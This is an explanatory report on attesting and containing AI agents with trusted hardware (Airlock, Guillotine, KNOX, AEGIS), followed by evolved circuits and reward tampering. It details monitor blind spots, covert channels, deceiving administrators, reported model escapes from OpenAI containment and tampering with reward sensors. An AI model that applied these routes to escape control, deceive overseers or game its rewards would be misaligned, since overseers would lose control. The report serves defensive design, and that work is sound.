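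This defeats a provider who answers test questions with the genuine model and serves everyone else a cheaper one. It doesn't help if the model behaves better when it detects a test, because the weights, and so the hash, are the same in both cases.

The prototype ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on three benchmarks, with 500 prompts for each. It used a Nitro Enclave without a GPU, so the team had to quantize the model, which lowers its numerical precision, to make it fit. In the table, only the GPU ran the model at higher precision. A token in the table is a word or part of one.

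| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At 1.84 tokens a second, a 300-token answer takes nearly three minutes. By Schnabl and colleagues' prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as a GPU. The 21.7-fold figure they report compares the ordinary processor with the GPU. Most of the extra cost comes from not using a GPU, and they expected a version with a protected GPU to cost about five times as much as ordinary inference. Benchmarks cited by Forough and colleagues suggest that version could cost less, since protection reduced the throughput of Nvidia's H100 by only 4–8%.

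The design also lets a provider test a quantized copy of a model and offer users the full version, with an attestation that the copy was made from it. The score then comes from a model that behaves somewhat differently from the one people use. Cai and colleagues treated secretly swapping such versions as a kind of fraud, so users should at least know which version was tested.

An audit gives evidence of how a model behaves across many questions, but it gives little evidence about an agent that adds its own prompts and tools, and every new model needs another audit. A guardrail proof covers each answer, and the developer can change the agent without repeating anything, but users learn only that the filter ran.

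### What lies outside the attested boundary

Much of the agent that Jin and colleagues tested ran outside the TEE or escaped measurement.

| Part | Where it ran | What a user can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper and filter code | Inside the TEE, measured | The exact code |
| Developer's private agent | Inside the TEE, not measured | That its output went through the filter |
| GPT-5.1 | Outside service | Which service the wrapper called |
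| Llama Guard 3 model | Outside service | Which service the wrapper called |
| Web search | Outside service | Which service the wrapper called |

Llama Guard 3, the model that decides what is unsafe, was also outside the trusted execution environment. The attestation shows that the wrapper requested the model's verdict from a service and was programmed to act on the reply, but not that Llama Guard 3 produced the reply. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust these services.

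A developer could run an open model on a protected GPU but could not do the same with GPT-5.1. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic documented a service that runs its models in attested TEEs. Ansari attributes this to the vendors' product decisions, because the technology already exists.

Stored memory is another gap. Agents often keep documents and past conversations in a vector store, a database that finds text by meaning. Forough and colleagues write that no deployed confidential computing framework protects these stores. An operator could also restore an old copy of the memory, erasing a user's recent instructions, and the agent's code would still pass attestation.

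An attested tool can still return false or harmful information. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, also lets a tool server claim any permissions. Forough and colleagues cite an analysis of 847 attack scenarios in which prompt injection succeeded 23–41% more often through this protocol than through comparable connections without it.

The gaps widen when agents delegate work to other agents. An ordinary attestation lets one party check one machine, but a request may pass from a coordinating agent to a specialist and then to a tool server. Forough and colleagues found no complete method for combining attestations along such a chain. Even if every machine passed, any agent along the way could change or misread the user's instructions, because they travel as ordinary language. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) simulates a network of agents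 from different organisations and checks an agent's model, tools and prompt against approved versions once, when a request enters the network.

Forough and colleagues compared seven systems in detail. Two directly protected tool calls, and one protected memory. None fully ensured freshness or resisted side channels.

One response is to put more of the agent inside the attested boundary, although this doesn't stop prompt injection. In *AgenTEE*, Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2026) gave the agent, its model and each outside application a separate attested virtual machine on the user's own device. This slowed the system by less than 5.15%, but they had to use a prototype because no commercial hardware yet supported the design.

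### Attesting what the agent does

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking an agent's actions instead of its code. The paper's system, AEGIS, is for shared supercomputers, where an agent has its user's full access and may read a data file containing hidden instructions.

Each job gets a signed profile that lists the files the agent may open, the network addresses it may contact, the tools it may run and how much data it may send. Software in the operating system records what the agent does and sends a signed report to a central verifier every second. If the agent breaks its profile, AEGIS can slow the job, cut off its access to files, suspend it or end it. The verifier also compares agents, so it can detect when one leaves data in a shared folder and another collects it.

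Li and colleagues tested AEGIS against four kinds of attack, with three trials of each. It caught all four kinds, after a median of about half a second. By then, the attacks had typically sent no more than 519 bytes. A faster attack could do more damage, since a one-gigabit connection can carry about 60 megabytes in half a second.

The test produced no false alarms in 42 legitimate actions, but that is a small sample. If each action independently had a probability $p$ of causing a false alarm, the chance of seeing none would be $(1-p)^{42}$. This is about 5% when $p$ is 0.07, so the test can't rule out a false alarm rate of about one in 14.

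The profile also has to be right. An agent may be able to leak a file without breaking any rule if it uses its permitted connection to a language model and stays within its data allowance. AEGIS can generate a profile from a description of the job, but Li and colleagues say people should review it where the stakes are high.

Despite the name, this attestation has no hardware root of trust. The monitor signs its own reports and depends on the operating system, so it can protect a supercomputer's owner from a hijacked agent, but an outsider who distrusts the owner can't rely on its reports. The attestation also works only if the agent can't take over its supervisor, which is a containment problem.

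*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) compares an agent's signed record of its actions to an aircraft crew's logbook, and hardware attestation to the sealed flight recorder. The signed record shows who authorised an action, while attestation shows whether the machine was in its approved state. Sokolov links the two by including a hash of the recorded outcome in the hardware's signed report. In a small test using a software emulation of the security chip, this link exposed a swapped model, a replayed report and a forged outcome.

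Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, put the monitor itself in a TEE, using Intel's TDX and an Nvidia H100. They designed KNOX for regulators who want to test an agent before its release without seeing the model's weights. A planning model first turns the user's request into an ordered list of tool calls, before the agent reads anything from outside. The monitor then allows an action $\alpha$ only if it matches the next planned call, $e_j$:

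$$H(\alpha) = H(e_j).$$

The monitor adds every allowed or blocked action to a chain of hashes, and the hardware signs the result, so a regulator can detect a deleted or altered entry. In tests with simulated tools, KNOX blocked every attempt to depart from the plan and added less than 1% to the running time. However, a call's details must match the plan as well as its tool, which leaves an agent little room to adapt to unexpected events. Duddu and colleagues accept this limitation for regulatory testing, where the number of blocked actions is useful evidence.

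Rules that require interpretation are harder to enforce. KNOX uses a language model to judge whether sharing personal data would break European or American privacy law. The model stopped every unlawful disclosure by two of the three agents tested but only 81.8% of those by the third, and it wrongly blocked 4% to 10% of lawful ones. KNOX's threat model also excludes physical attacks, and Duddu and colleagues say its guarantees will hold against TEE.fail and similar methods only after manufacturers build defences into the hardware.

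## Guillotine and Airlock: two hardware designs for containing AI

An ordinary TEE protects a program from the computer that runs it, whereas containment protects everything else from the program. In the earlier email example, the customer worried that the cloud operator would read the mail. Even with an honest operator, the agent itself may be dangerous because hidden instructions have redirected it or its training produced unintended behaviour. The owner then needs hardware that restricts the agent to its approved channels even if the agent takes over the operating system around it.

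*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) sets out requirements for a container for testing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The container should block unintended inputs and outputs, keep the system from altering its own logs, and run checks that the system can't remove. Researchers should also be able to repeat a test exactly, restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards, and run several tests at once without the systems communicating. People learn whether an AI is dangerous by testing it, but the test may itself be unsafe if the AI is capable enough to escape.

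### Why a TEE does not contain what runs inside it

A confidential virtual machine meets few of these requirements. It does not restrict what the agent sends out, and it normally shares some memory with the host because it relies on the host for network and disk access. If the agent takes control of the operating system inside the TEE, it can rewrite the logs there.

The host can always cut the network connection or shut the machine down, but someone has to decide when, and the TEE hides much of the evidence. In an ordinary cloud, a security team can examine a suspicious virtual machine from the hypervisor without relying on any software inside it, a technique called virtual machine introspection. Qu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *RealmEye*, point out that this doesn't work on confidential virtual machines, because the hardware stops the hypervisor from looking inside. The isolation therefore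 "blinds" even the machine's owner to an intruder who has broken in over the network.

RealmEye restores inspection on Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), a rival to Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. It puts the inspector in the trusted firmware that manages the confidential virtual machines. The firmware reads a machine's memory directly and encrypts the results it sends to the owner, so the host learns nothing from them. It can also choose when to scan, because a hostile host that knew the schedule could warn an intruder to hide. On a simulated Arm processor, Qu and colleagues detected both a hidden process and the altered system table that concealed it. This shows that an owner can keep a machine confidential from the host and still inspect it. But the inspector becomes part of the trusted computing base, and it looks for tampering with the operating system, so it would miss an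 agent that misbehaves through ordinary, permitted commands.

The conflict is harder to resolve when the people who want to inspect are the ones the TEE is meant to exclude. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring that starts with classifiers reading a model's internal activity at every token it produces. Automated investigators then examine suspicious cases, including the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI can do this because it can see its own training runs. Apple and Meta promise that none of their staff, including any safety team, can see users' requests. They could run an automatic monitor inside the protected system that sends out only alerts. But even an alert would reveal something about a private conversation, and staff could not check it against the text.

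### Guillotine's separate processors

In *Guillotine*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) proposed a computer designed from the start to hold a dangerous model. They wrote the paper for an operating systems workshop and built no prototype. They assume the model has finished training and is in use, and that it may study its own container to find a way out.

On an ordinary server, a hypervisor and the virtual machines it supervises take turns on the same processor cores. Each leaves traces in the caches and other internal structures they share, and those traces can become side channels. Guillotine removes this sharing by running the model and the supervisor on separate cores, each group with its own memory. The connections between the two groups work in one direction. A supervisor core can pause a model core, read and change its memory, run it one instruction at a time, erase its internal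 state or switch it off, but the model's cores have no wires to the supervisor's memory.

The supervisor can also lock the model's memory so that the model can't add or rewrite executable code. This is meant to stop the model from improving itself while it runs. Apple already uses a similar lock to protect the core of its operating systems, and Mickens and colleagues expect the supervisor's lock to be cheap to build.

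The model can reach the outside world only through a supervisor core. To look up a customer's record, for example, it writes a request in a small area of shared memory and signals the supervisor. The supervisor examines the request and, if it seems reasonable, queries the database and puts the answer in the shared area. The same procedure applies to networks, disks, industrial machinery and even the GPUs that do most of the model's computing. A hardware filter limits how often the model can signal, so it can't overwhelm the supervisor with requests.

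Guillotine puts attestation to a new use, confirming that a container is sound before an untrusted program goes inside. Before an administrator loads a model, the control console checks that the machine is genuine Guillotine hardware running an approved supervisor. Mickens and colleagues also want people to inspect the building for tampering and for extra equipment, in case the model has persuaded a technician to install some. When a Guillotine machine connects to another computer, its certificate identifies it as hosting a potentially dangerous model. Two Guillotine machines will not connect to each other, so their models can't cooperate on improving themselves.

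### Six levels and seven administrators

If the model misbehaves, Guillotine can restrict it in stages.

| Level | What happens | How people can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard | The model uses its approved channels under normal supervision | – |
| 2. Probation | The supervisor restricts inputs or outputs, or keeps more detailed logs | Vote |
| 3. Severed | The model loses every channel, but its cores stay on so that people can examine it | Vote |
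| 4. Offline | All cores lose power, and switches physically disconnect the network and power cables | Vote and reconnect the cables |
| 5. Decapitation | The system damages the cables | Replace the cables by hand |
| 6. Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the cores and the surrounding equipment | Rebuild |

The supervisor can move the model to a stricter level by itself but can never relax the level. Relaxing it takes the agreement of five of the seven administrators, and tightening it takes three. A model would therefore have to deceive at least five administrators either to gain more freedom or to prevent them from restricting it, because any three who remain sceptical can both block a relaxation and vote for a stricter level.

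Suppose the model has a 10% chance of deceiving each administrator, independently of the rest. The chance that it deceives at least five is

$$\sum_{i=5}^{7} \binom{7}{i}\, 0.1^i\, 0.9^{7-i} \approx 0.0002,$$

or about 0.02%, compared with 10% if one person were in charge. The independence is optimistic, because an argument that persuades one administrator may well persuade their colleagues. Babcock and colleagues cite role-playing experiments in which a person acting as the AI talked the gatekeeper into releasing it, although the gatekeeper had money at stake.

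A low threshold for tightening also makes sabotage easier. Guillotine sets no higher threshold for the destructive levels, so three administrators could have the data centre flooded. If each administrator has the same invented 10% chance of being deceived, the chance that at least three of the seven are deceived is about 2.6%. That is tolerable if the result is an unnecessary pause, but a saboteur might want to cause permanent damage. It would make sense to require more votes for levels 5 and 6, which do such damage, than for level 4, which already disconnects every cable.

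### Physical disconnection as a fail-safe

Software that stops an AI system has to work when something else has gone wrong. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that an automatic shutdown at OpenAI failed during a containment breach in September 2026. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the model ran for another two and a half hours.

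In Guillotine, by contrast, the control console and supervisor cores keep exchanging short messages called heartbeats, and the system goes offline if either side stops receiving them. A broken cable or a crashed console therefore stops the model, whereas a system that waits for a stop command would keep running. The hardware watchdog that Birkholz and colleagues describe works on the same principle. Heartbeats do not help if someone takes over the console and keeps sending them, which is one reason to keep the voting rule in a separate security module.

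Even when disconnection works, it can't bring back data or copies of the model that have already left. Babcock and colleagues add that air-gapping, which means keeping a computer off the network from the start, doesn't protect the test results or the hardware from the system being tested. Developers may also make unplanned connections to get around technical problems. An accessible off switch is useful only while the AI can't circumvent it and somebody has a reason to press it.

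### What Guillotine would cost and what it assumes

Mickens and colleagues accept that Guillotine would make a model more expensive to run, but they give no figures. An operator would need new processors, with some cores and memory reserved for supervision, as well as people to vote and inspect. The supervisor's software should also be mathematically proven correct, which takes a great deal of labour.

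The mediated route to the GPU could be the largest running cost. As a hypothetical example, take a model that spends 20 milliseconds on each token and makes 500 separate requests to its GPU in that time. If the supervisor adds 10 microseconds to each request, the delay is

$$500 \times 10\ \mu\text{s} = 5\ \text{ms}$$

per token, and the model's speed falls from 50 tokens a second to 40. Combining requests would reduce the delay, but it would also give the supervisor larger and more complicated requests to check.

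Babcock and colleagues classify containment measures by their burden on developers. Light measures take about as much effort as adopting a software library, medium ones noticeably slow the work, and heavy ones severely reduce the system's usefulness or make it much harder to develop. Guillotine is probably a heavy measure, and companies under competitive pressure would be reluctant to adopt it voluntarily. Mickens and colleagues therefore want laws to require it for models that pose systemic risks and to reduce legal liability for companies that comply.

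Guillotine also depends on a detector that recognises when a model is misbehaving, which its designers leave to others to develop. They treat it as a black box that receives evidence from the supervisor and returns a verdict, and they include it in the trusted computing base. The detector could filter prompts and outputs, or watch the model's internal activity and interrupt a dangerous response. But the designers argue for containment because nobody can fully understand what happens inside a large model and the methods for interpreting it are fragile. The same problem applies to the supervisor, even though it can read every number in the model's memory.

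OpenAI estimates that its monitoring, an example of a working detector, adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity being monitored. The system aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Even if both time limits are met, the activity could continue for an hour after detection. The delay is partly due to false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flags one token in a million would raise 1,000 false alarms in a billion tokens, so it can't shut the model down each time.

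Some of Guillotine's protection works independently of the detector. If the supervisor provides no route to the internet, the model has none, regardless of the detector's output. Fixed restrictions like this seem to be the most dependable part of the design, and Airlock is built around them.

### Airlock's two virtual machines

*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) covers the latest of several incidents in which agents got out of environments meant to confine them. OpenAI responded partly by moving training into offline environments, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It also had its strongest models attack the new boundaries, and the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines.

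*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) starts from these incidents. The team, from Imperial College London and Microsoft, released the design with a working prototype in November 2026. Several of them had worked on AgenTEE, which also divides an agent among attested virtual machines but doesn't address a malicious agent.

Many agents run under a supervisor, a program that decides which files and websites the agent may use. If both run on the same operating system, an agent that takes over that system can also take over its supervisor. Putting both in one confidential virtual machine protects them from the host but not from each other. Airlock uses Arm's CCA to give each its own confidential virtual machine. The supervisor's virtual machine is an ordinary TEE, which keeps out both the host and the agent. The agent's is further restricted so that it can't share memory with the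 host.

Suppose a user asks the agent to book a train ticket.

1. The trusted firmware checks the measurements of both machines. It then gives them a region of memory that only they share and closes off any memory that the agent's machine shares with the host. Neither the agent nor the host can reverse this while the machines run.
2. The user gives the supervisor a list of permitted websites, a list of permitted files and the password for the booking site. The agent receives a fake password.
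3. The agent asks to connect to the booking site. Its request passes through the shared memory to the supervisor, which compares it with the list.
4. If the list allows the connection, the supervisor writes a record to a ledger on Microsoft's cloud and waits for a signed receipt.
5. The supervisor opens the connection, substitutes the real password and relays the traffic.

Requests for files take the same route but don't wait for a receipt. The supervisor sends their records to the ledger every two seconds by default. When nothing is happening, it sends a record every ten seconds so that an auditor can tell an idle agent from a ledger that has stopped working. The supervisor's attestation covers its own software, the identity of the agent's machine and the restriction on that machine's memory. A booking site could use this attestation and the ledger to confirm that a request came from an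 agent confined under a known policy.

### What Airlock guarantees

Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the agent has escaped its software sandbox and controls the whole operating system of its virtual machine. They also allow for a malicious host that cooperates with it. Under those conditions they make four guarantees:

- The agent's requests for files and network connections remain subject to the user's policy.
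- The agent can't read the passwords and keys that the supervisor holds.
- The host can't read or alter what passes between the two machines, or impersonate either one.
- The agent can't prevent or change the supervisor's records.

The records are partly protected even if the agent later compromises the supervisor. The ledger only accepts additions, so earlier entries remain intact, and the agent could suppress only the last few seconds of file accesses and minor network activity. The other three guarantees would no longer hold.

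These guarantees depend on the processor, its firmware and everything in the supervisor's virtual machine, including a full Linux kernel. The kernel is a lot of software to trust against an agent that is good at finding flaws, but Airlock lets the agent reach only a small part of it, through one connection for files and another for network traffic. The guarantees also depend on the user choosing a sensible policy and the ledger working as promised.

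Airlock treats physical attacks as out of scope, as the chip makers do in their response to TEE.fail. This matters less here, because an agent confined to software can't open a server by itself. It could still persuade a person to open one, which Guillotine's inspections are meant to address. Airlock also doesn't guarantee that the agent's answers are correct or that the system stays available.

Airlock also excludes a larger threat, the misuse of services that the policy permits. If the agent may use a company's email service, Airlock will let it send a damaging email. The ledger records details of the connection, such as its destination, but not the contents of the message. A narrower policy reduces this risk but makes the agent less useful.

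The language model is one of these permitted services. In the tests, the agent's program ran inside Airlock, while the model that chose its actions, GPT-6.1 Sol, ran on OpenAI's servers. Airlock therefore limits what the model can do on the user's machine but doesn't contain the model itself, which Guillotine is meant to do. Everything the agent sends to the model is allowed to leave the container.

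### What the prototype measured

No commercial processor with Arm's CCA was available, so Abdollahi and colleagues used an emulator to check that Airlock worked and measured its speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a low-cost development board. The board lacks the hardware that enforces CCA's isolation and imitates that hardware in software. The speed measurements are therefore estimates, and the case for Airlock's security rests on an analysis of its design. Nobody has yet tested Airlock against a capable agent on hardware that enforces the isolation.

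The table compares Airlock with the same software in a single virtual machine. A socket is the standard software connection that programs use to exchange data.

| Test | Result with Airlock |
|---|---|
| Small writes straight to disk | 13% lower throughput, 14% longer delay |
| Large reads and writes straight to disk | up to 10% lower throughput |
| Reads from files already in memory | within 1% |
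| Small writes, each forced to disk before the next | 35% lower throughput, 2.5 times the delay |
| Round trip of a 64-byte message | 12% shorter |
| Round trip of a 256-kilobyte message | 118% longer |
| Bulk data through a socket | 51–70% lower throughput |

Abdollahi and colleagues summarise the loss in file performance and small-message latency as under 15%. That figure excludes forced writes, which databases use to avoid losing data in a crash. It also doesn't show that the smallest messages travelled faster than before.

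Despite the large drop in socket throughput, the connection still carried 4.1 to 13.5 gigabits a second. The board's network port handles only 2.5, so the internet connection would usually be the bottleneck. The loss could matter more on a server with a much faster network.

The team also gave an agent 12 tasks, six times each. With Airlock, the average time rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds (7%), or to 95.0 seconds (11%) with the ledger switched on. Most of the ledger's extra time came from waiting for receipts, because an average task opened 14.6 new connections and each waited about a quarter of a second. The number of steps the agent took varied between runs, so small differences mean little. For example, tasks that mainly used the disk finished 4% sooner with Airlock because the agent happened to take fewer steps. The team did not check whether the agent's answers were right.

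These percentages are low partly because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. With Airlock, the work on the local machine took 33% longer, 20.7 seconds instead of 15.5. If the model had answered ten times as fast and nothing else had changed, the totals would have been about 26.4 seconds without Airlock and 32.7 with it, an increase of 24%. The percentage slowdown from Airlock will therefore grow as models get faster, although Abdollahi and colleagues expect real CCA hardware to reduce the delays. Airlock is still light or medium containment by Babcock and colleagues' standard, and a company could plausibly accept it without a law requiring it.

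Adoption depends more on the hardware. Abdollahi and colleagues name Nvidia's Vera and Microsoft's Cobalt as processors that could support the design. A version for Intel or AMD processors would need those companies' cooperation, and AMD's technology would be harder to adapt. The supervisor could instead run on a network card with its own processors, an approach Nvidia is promoting for its BlueField-4.

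### The channels that remain

Airlock reduces but doesn't eliminate an agent's opportunities to communicate covertly with a hostile host. Abdollahi and colleagues list the remaining channels: the few device accesses that the host still handles, the timing of those accesses, the processor's internal structures, performance counters and competition for shared resources. Guillotine's separate cores and memory would remove many of the channels inside the processor, but would require new chips. A model running on Guillotine could still try to hide information in outputs that the supervisor approves. Babcock and colleagues give the example of a message concealed in an image and advise treating even log files with care if the AI is capable enough.

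Both designs start from a list of the ways a program can affect its surroundings. That list may omit physical effects of the processor, such as radio emissions.

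## Thompson's evolved circuit and the problem of embedded agents

A chip can do things that its designers never described. In the best-known demonstration, at the University of Sussex in the 1990s, Adrian Thompson had a computer develop a circuit by trial and error on a real chip, without making it follow the usual rules of electronic design. Thompson (1996) reported in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* that the circuit worked partly through effects that its wiring diagram does not show.

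### Selecting a circuit on a real chip

The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small logic cells that software can rewire. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of its 64-by-64 grid. Each cell could combine signals from its four neighbours, and a string of 1,800 bits set the functions and connections of all 100 cells.

The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone. Ideally, its output would stay at 5 volts for one tone and at zero for the other. A clock to time the wave would make the task easy, but Thompson supplied no clock and no parts outside the chip. A signal crosses a cell in under five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts 0.1 milliseconds, at least 20,000 times as long. Many people had thought the task impossible.

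The search worked like selective breeding:

1. The computer generated 50 random strings and configured the chip with each in turn.
2. It fed each circuit ten half-second tones, five of each pitch in random order, and added up the output voltage during each tone.
3. It scored the circuit by how differently it responded to the two pitches:

$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{10}\left|\, k_1 \sum_{t \in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2 \sum_{t \in S_{10}} i_t \,\right|$$

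Here $i_t$ is the total for tone $t$, and $S_1$ and $S_{10}$ are the sets of low and high tones. Thompson set the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ so that a circuit that copied its input to its output would score zero.
4. It kept the best string and bred 49 new ones, choosing high scorers more often as parents. It often combined two parents, and it flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string. Then it returned to step 2.

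None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. After 220 generations, the best one did little more than copy its input. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and by about 4,100 the last stray spikes had gone. Thompson let the search run to generation 5,000. At five seconds per circuit, the tests took $50 \times 5{,}000 \times 5 = 1.25$ million seconds, or about two weeks.

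### Cells with no connection to the output

Thompson then looked for the parts of the circuit that did nothing. He traced every path that could lead to the output and identified the cells on none of them. A program also held cells at constant values and checked whether performance fell. Only 32 cells affected performance, and some of those had no connected path to the output. Holding one of them constant badly degraded the circuit, although no neighbouring cell used its result.

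These cells must have affected the others through something other than the normal wires. Thompson suggested the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling between neighbours. Later analysis showed that these cells all lay on or beside signal paths with critical timing. It also showed that while the input was high, the circuit settled into a fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds and stayed there. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse, it had responded correctly to the pulse's length. Some physical property of the chip must have stored that information, possibly a slow build-up of charge, but the analysis did not identify it. The circuit never worked in simulation or when rebuilt from separate chips.

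This was possible because logic gates are made of transistors, which can take any voltage between high and low. Designers get reliable ones and zeros by making the rest of the circuit wait until the voltages settle. Thompson did not require this wait, so the search could use everything the transistors did before their voltages settled.

The circuit was sensitive to its surroundings, but less fragile than its reputation suggests. Thompson loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip. The circuit that had been best scored about 7% worse there, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The original circuit also did worse on a different chip of the same type. It worked perfectly over the 10°C range the chip had experienced during the search. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with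 a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for one of the tones flickered. As a remedy, he proposed scoring each circuit on about ten chips at once, from different batches and at different temperatures.

### The oscillator that was a radio

*The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search that unintentionally produced a sensor. Layzell wanted a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular wave, without the capacitors that normally set the timing. The search built circuits from ten transistors on a board of programmable switches. Early attempts that rewarded only genuine oscillation failed, so Layzell also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was noise.

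Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits had amplified radio signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough to pass as oscillation during a two-millisecond test. The copper tracks on the circuit board acted as the aerial. The scoring rule, which did not mention radio, contributed to this result by rewarding amplification.

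Other circuits depended on equipment in the laboratory. Some had incorporated the oscilloscope measuring them into their wiring and stopped working when it was unplugged. Another stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench, despite filters on the mains supply.

Bird and Layzell argue that this could hardly have happened in a simulation. A programmer has to decide in advance which outside influences can affect which components, so a simulated circuit cannot pick up radio waves unless the programmer has modelled them. Even when the researchers simulated the successful oscillators afterwards, with all the stray capacitance they expected, the simulated circuits did not oscillate.

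The experiments show that selection can produce circuits that rely on physics missing from the designer's model. An inventory of a machine's sensors may therefore be incomplete, because a strip of copper can act as a sensor. But neither circuit had goals or any model of its surroundings. Thompson's search also needed 250,000 tests on the chip itself and complete freedom to rewire it. An AI agent running as software on an ordinary processor has no such freedom, and the rules of digital design suppress most of the effects involved. The agent can still change the processor's timing and power use, as side-channel attacks show. These two circuits provide no evidence about whether an agent would discover and use such effects deliberately.

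### An agent inside its own world

Most theories of rational choice place the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain what goes wrong with this. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and never has to think about himself, because he isn't in it. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change and is part of it.

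An embedded agent like Emmy differs from Alexei in four ways. It has no well-defined channels for input and output. It is smaller than its environment, so it can't hold a complete model of it. It can reason about and change itself. It is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. The first and last differences matter most for hardware, because the warehouse door could knock its own force sensor out of place.

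The standard theoretical model of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and discards those that don't match its observations. It gives each remaining program $q$ the weight

$$2^{-\ell(q)},$$

where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward. But no computer can run AIXI exactly, so AIXI itself doesn't appear in any of the worlds it considers. If it operated the warehouse door, it could not represent the possibility of the door crushing the computer it runs on. It could only predict what it would observe next, as if it would still be there to observe it.

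Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, try to prove that AIXI has the failures people commonly attribute to it. They focus on a variant that predicts its own actions as well as its observations, instead of treating the actions as coming from outside.

Being part of the world complicates even a choice between a $5 note and a $10 note. A standard way to evaluate an action $A$ is to work out the probability of each result $B$ given that action:

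$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(B \,\&\, A)}{P(A)}.$$

If the agent knows itself well enough to be certain it won't take the $5, $P(A)$ is zero for that action and the formula gives zero divided by zero. Demski and Garrabrant also describe an agent that searches for proofs about the results of its actions. Given enough time, it proves that taking the $10 would yield nothing, so it takes the $5. The proof is valid because the agent does take the $5, which makes the statement "the agent takes the $10" false, and a false statement implies anything.

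### The task, the sensor and the reward

The missing boundary creates a practical problem for an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program awards numerical rewards for good results. The program and the sensors that produce the reward are in the same world as the agent, which may be able to alter them. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between the things such an agent might influence.

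Suppose the warehouse agent earns a point for every minute that the door is shut, as reported by a switch on the door frame. In a slightly simplified version of their notation, the reward at time $t$ is

$$R_t = R\big(\,O(S_t;\, \Theta^O_t)\,;\ \Theta^R_t\,\big).$$

$S_t$ is the state of the world, including the door. $\Theta^O_t$ describes how the switch's reading depends on that state, and $\Theta^R_t$ is the current reward program. The agent can raise its reward by changing any of the three.

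| What the agent changes | Example | Is the door shut? |
|---|---|---|
| The state of the world, $S_t$ | It shuts the door | Yes |
| The link between the world and the reading, $\Theta^O_t$ | It wedges a box against the switch | No |
| The reward program, $\Theta^R_t$ | It edits the program to award a point every second | No |

Only shutting the door does the intended task. Attestation would help against an edited reward program if the hardware measured the program again after the edit. It would not detect the box, because the box leaves the code unchanged. Everitt and colleagues also count interference with the people or messages that update the reward program as tampering, for example when an agent forges a software update from its manufacturer.

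A small grid world illustrates sensor tampering. An agent should push diamonds into a goal area, but it can also add fake diamonds to its own view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. If it puts fakes in all four squares it can see and walks to the goal, it gets more reward than it would by delivering the one real diamond.

Both kinds of tampering have possible remedies. To protect the reward program, designers can make the agent judge every plan by its current program, so it gains nothing by switching to one that gives higher rewards. To deal with sensor tampering, they can base the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of the raw reading. An agent that has wedged the switch knows the door is open and earns no points, as long as the reward program interprets the agent's beliefs correctly.

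Everitt and colleagues support these remedies with causal diagrams, in which arrows show what can affect what. However capable an agent is, it can have an incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from its actions through that thing to its reward. This result depends on the diagram containing every arrow. For the remedy based on beliefs, they assume that the agent's predictive model is private, meaning that neither the model nor its beliefs directly affect the outside world. But a real computer's power draw and radio emissions vary with what it computes. In Thompson's chip, cells affected each other without a wire connecting them, so a diagram based on the wiring would have missed those arrows.

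### What a proof about hardware covers

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a design meets a stated requirement in every case, not just in the cases that somebody tested. The proof is about a model of the device. Write $B(M)$ for everything the model can do, $B(D)$ for everything the physical device can do, and $S$ for the set of safe behaviours. Verification establishes that $B(M) \subseteq S$, so the model never does anything unsafe. To conclude that the device is safe, engineers also need

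$$B(D) \subseteq B(M),$$

which means that the device never does anything the model can't do. No proof about the model can establish this. It has to come from measurement, inspection and knowledge of how the device was made.

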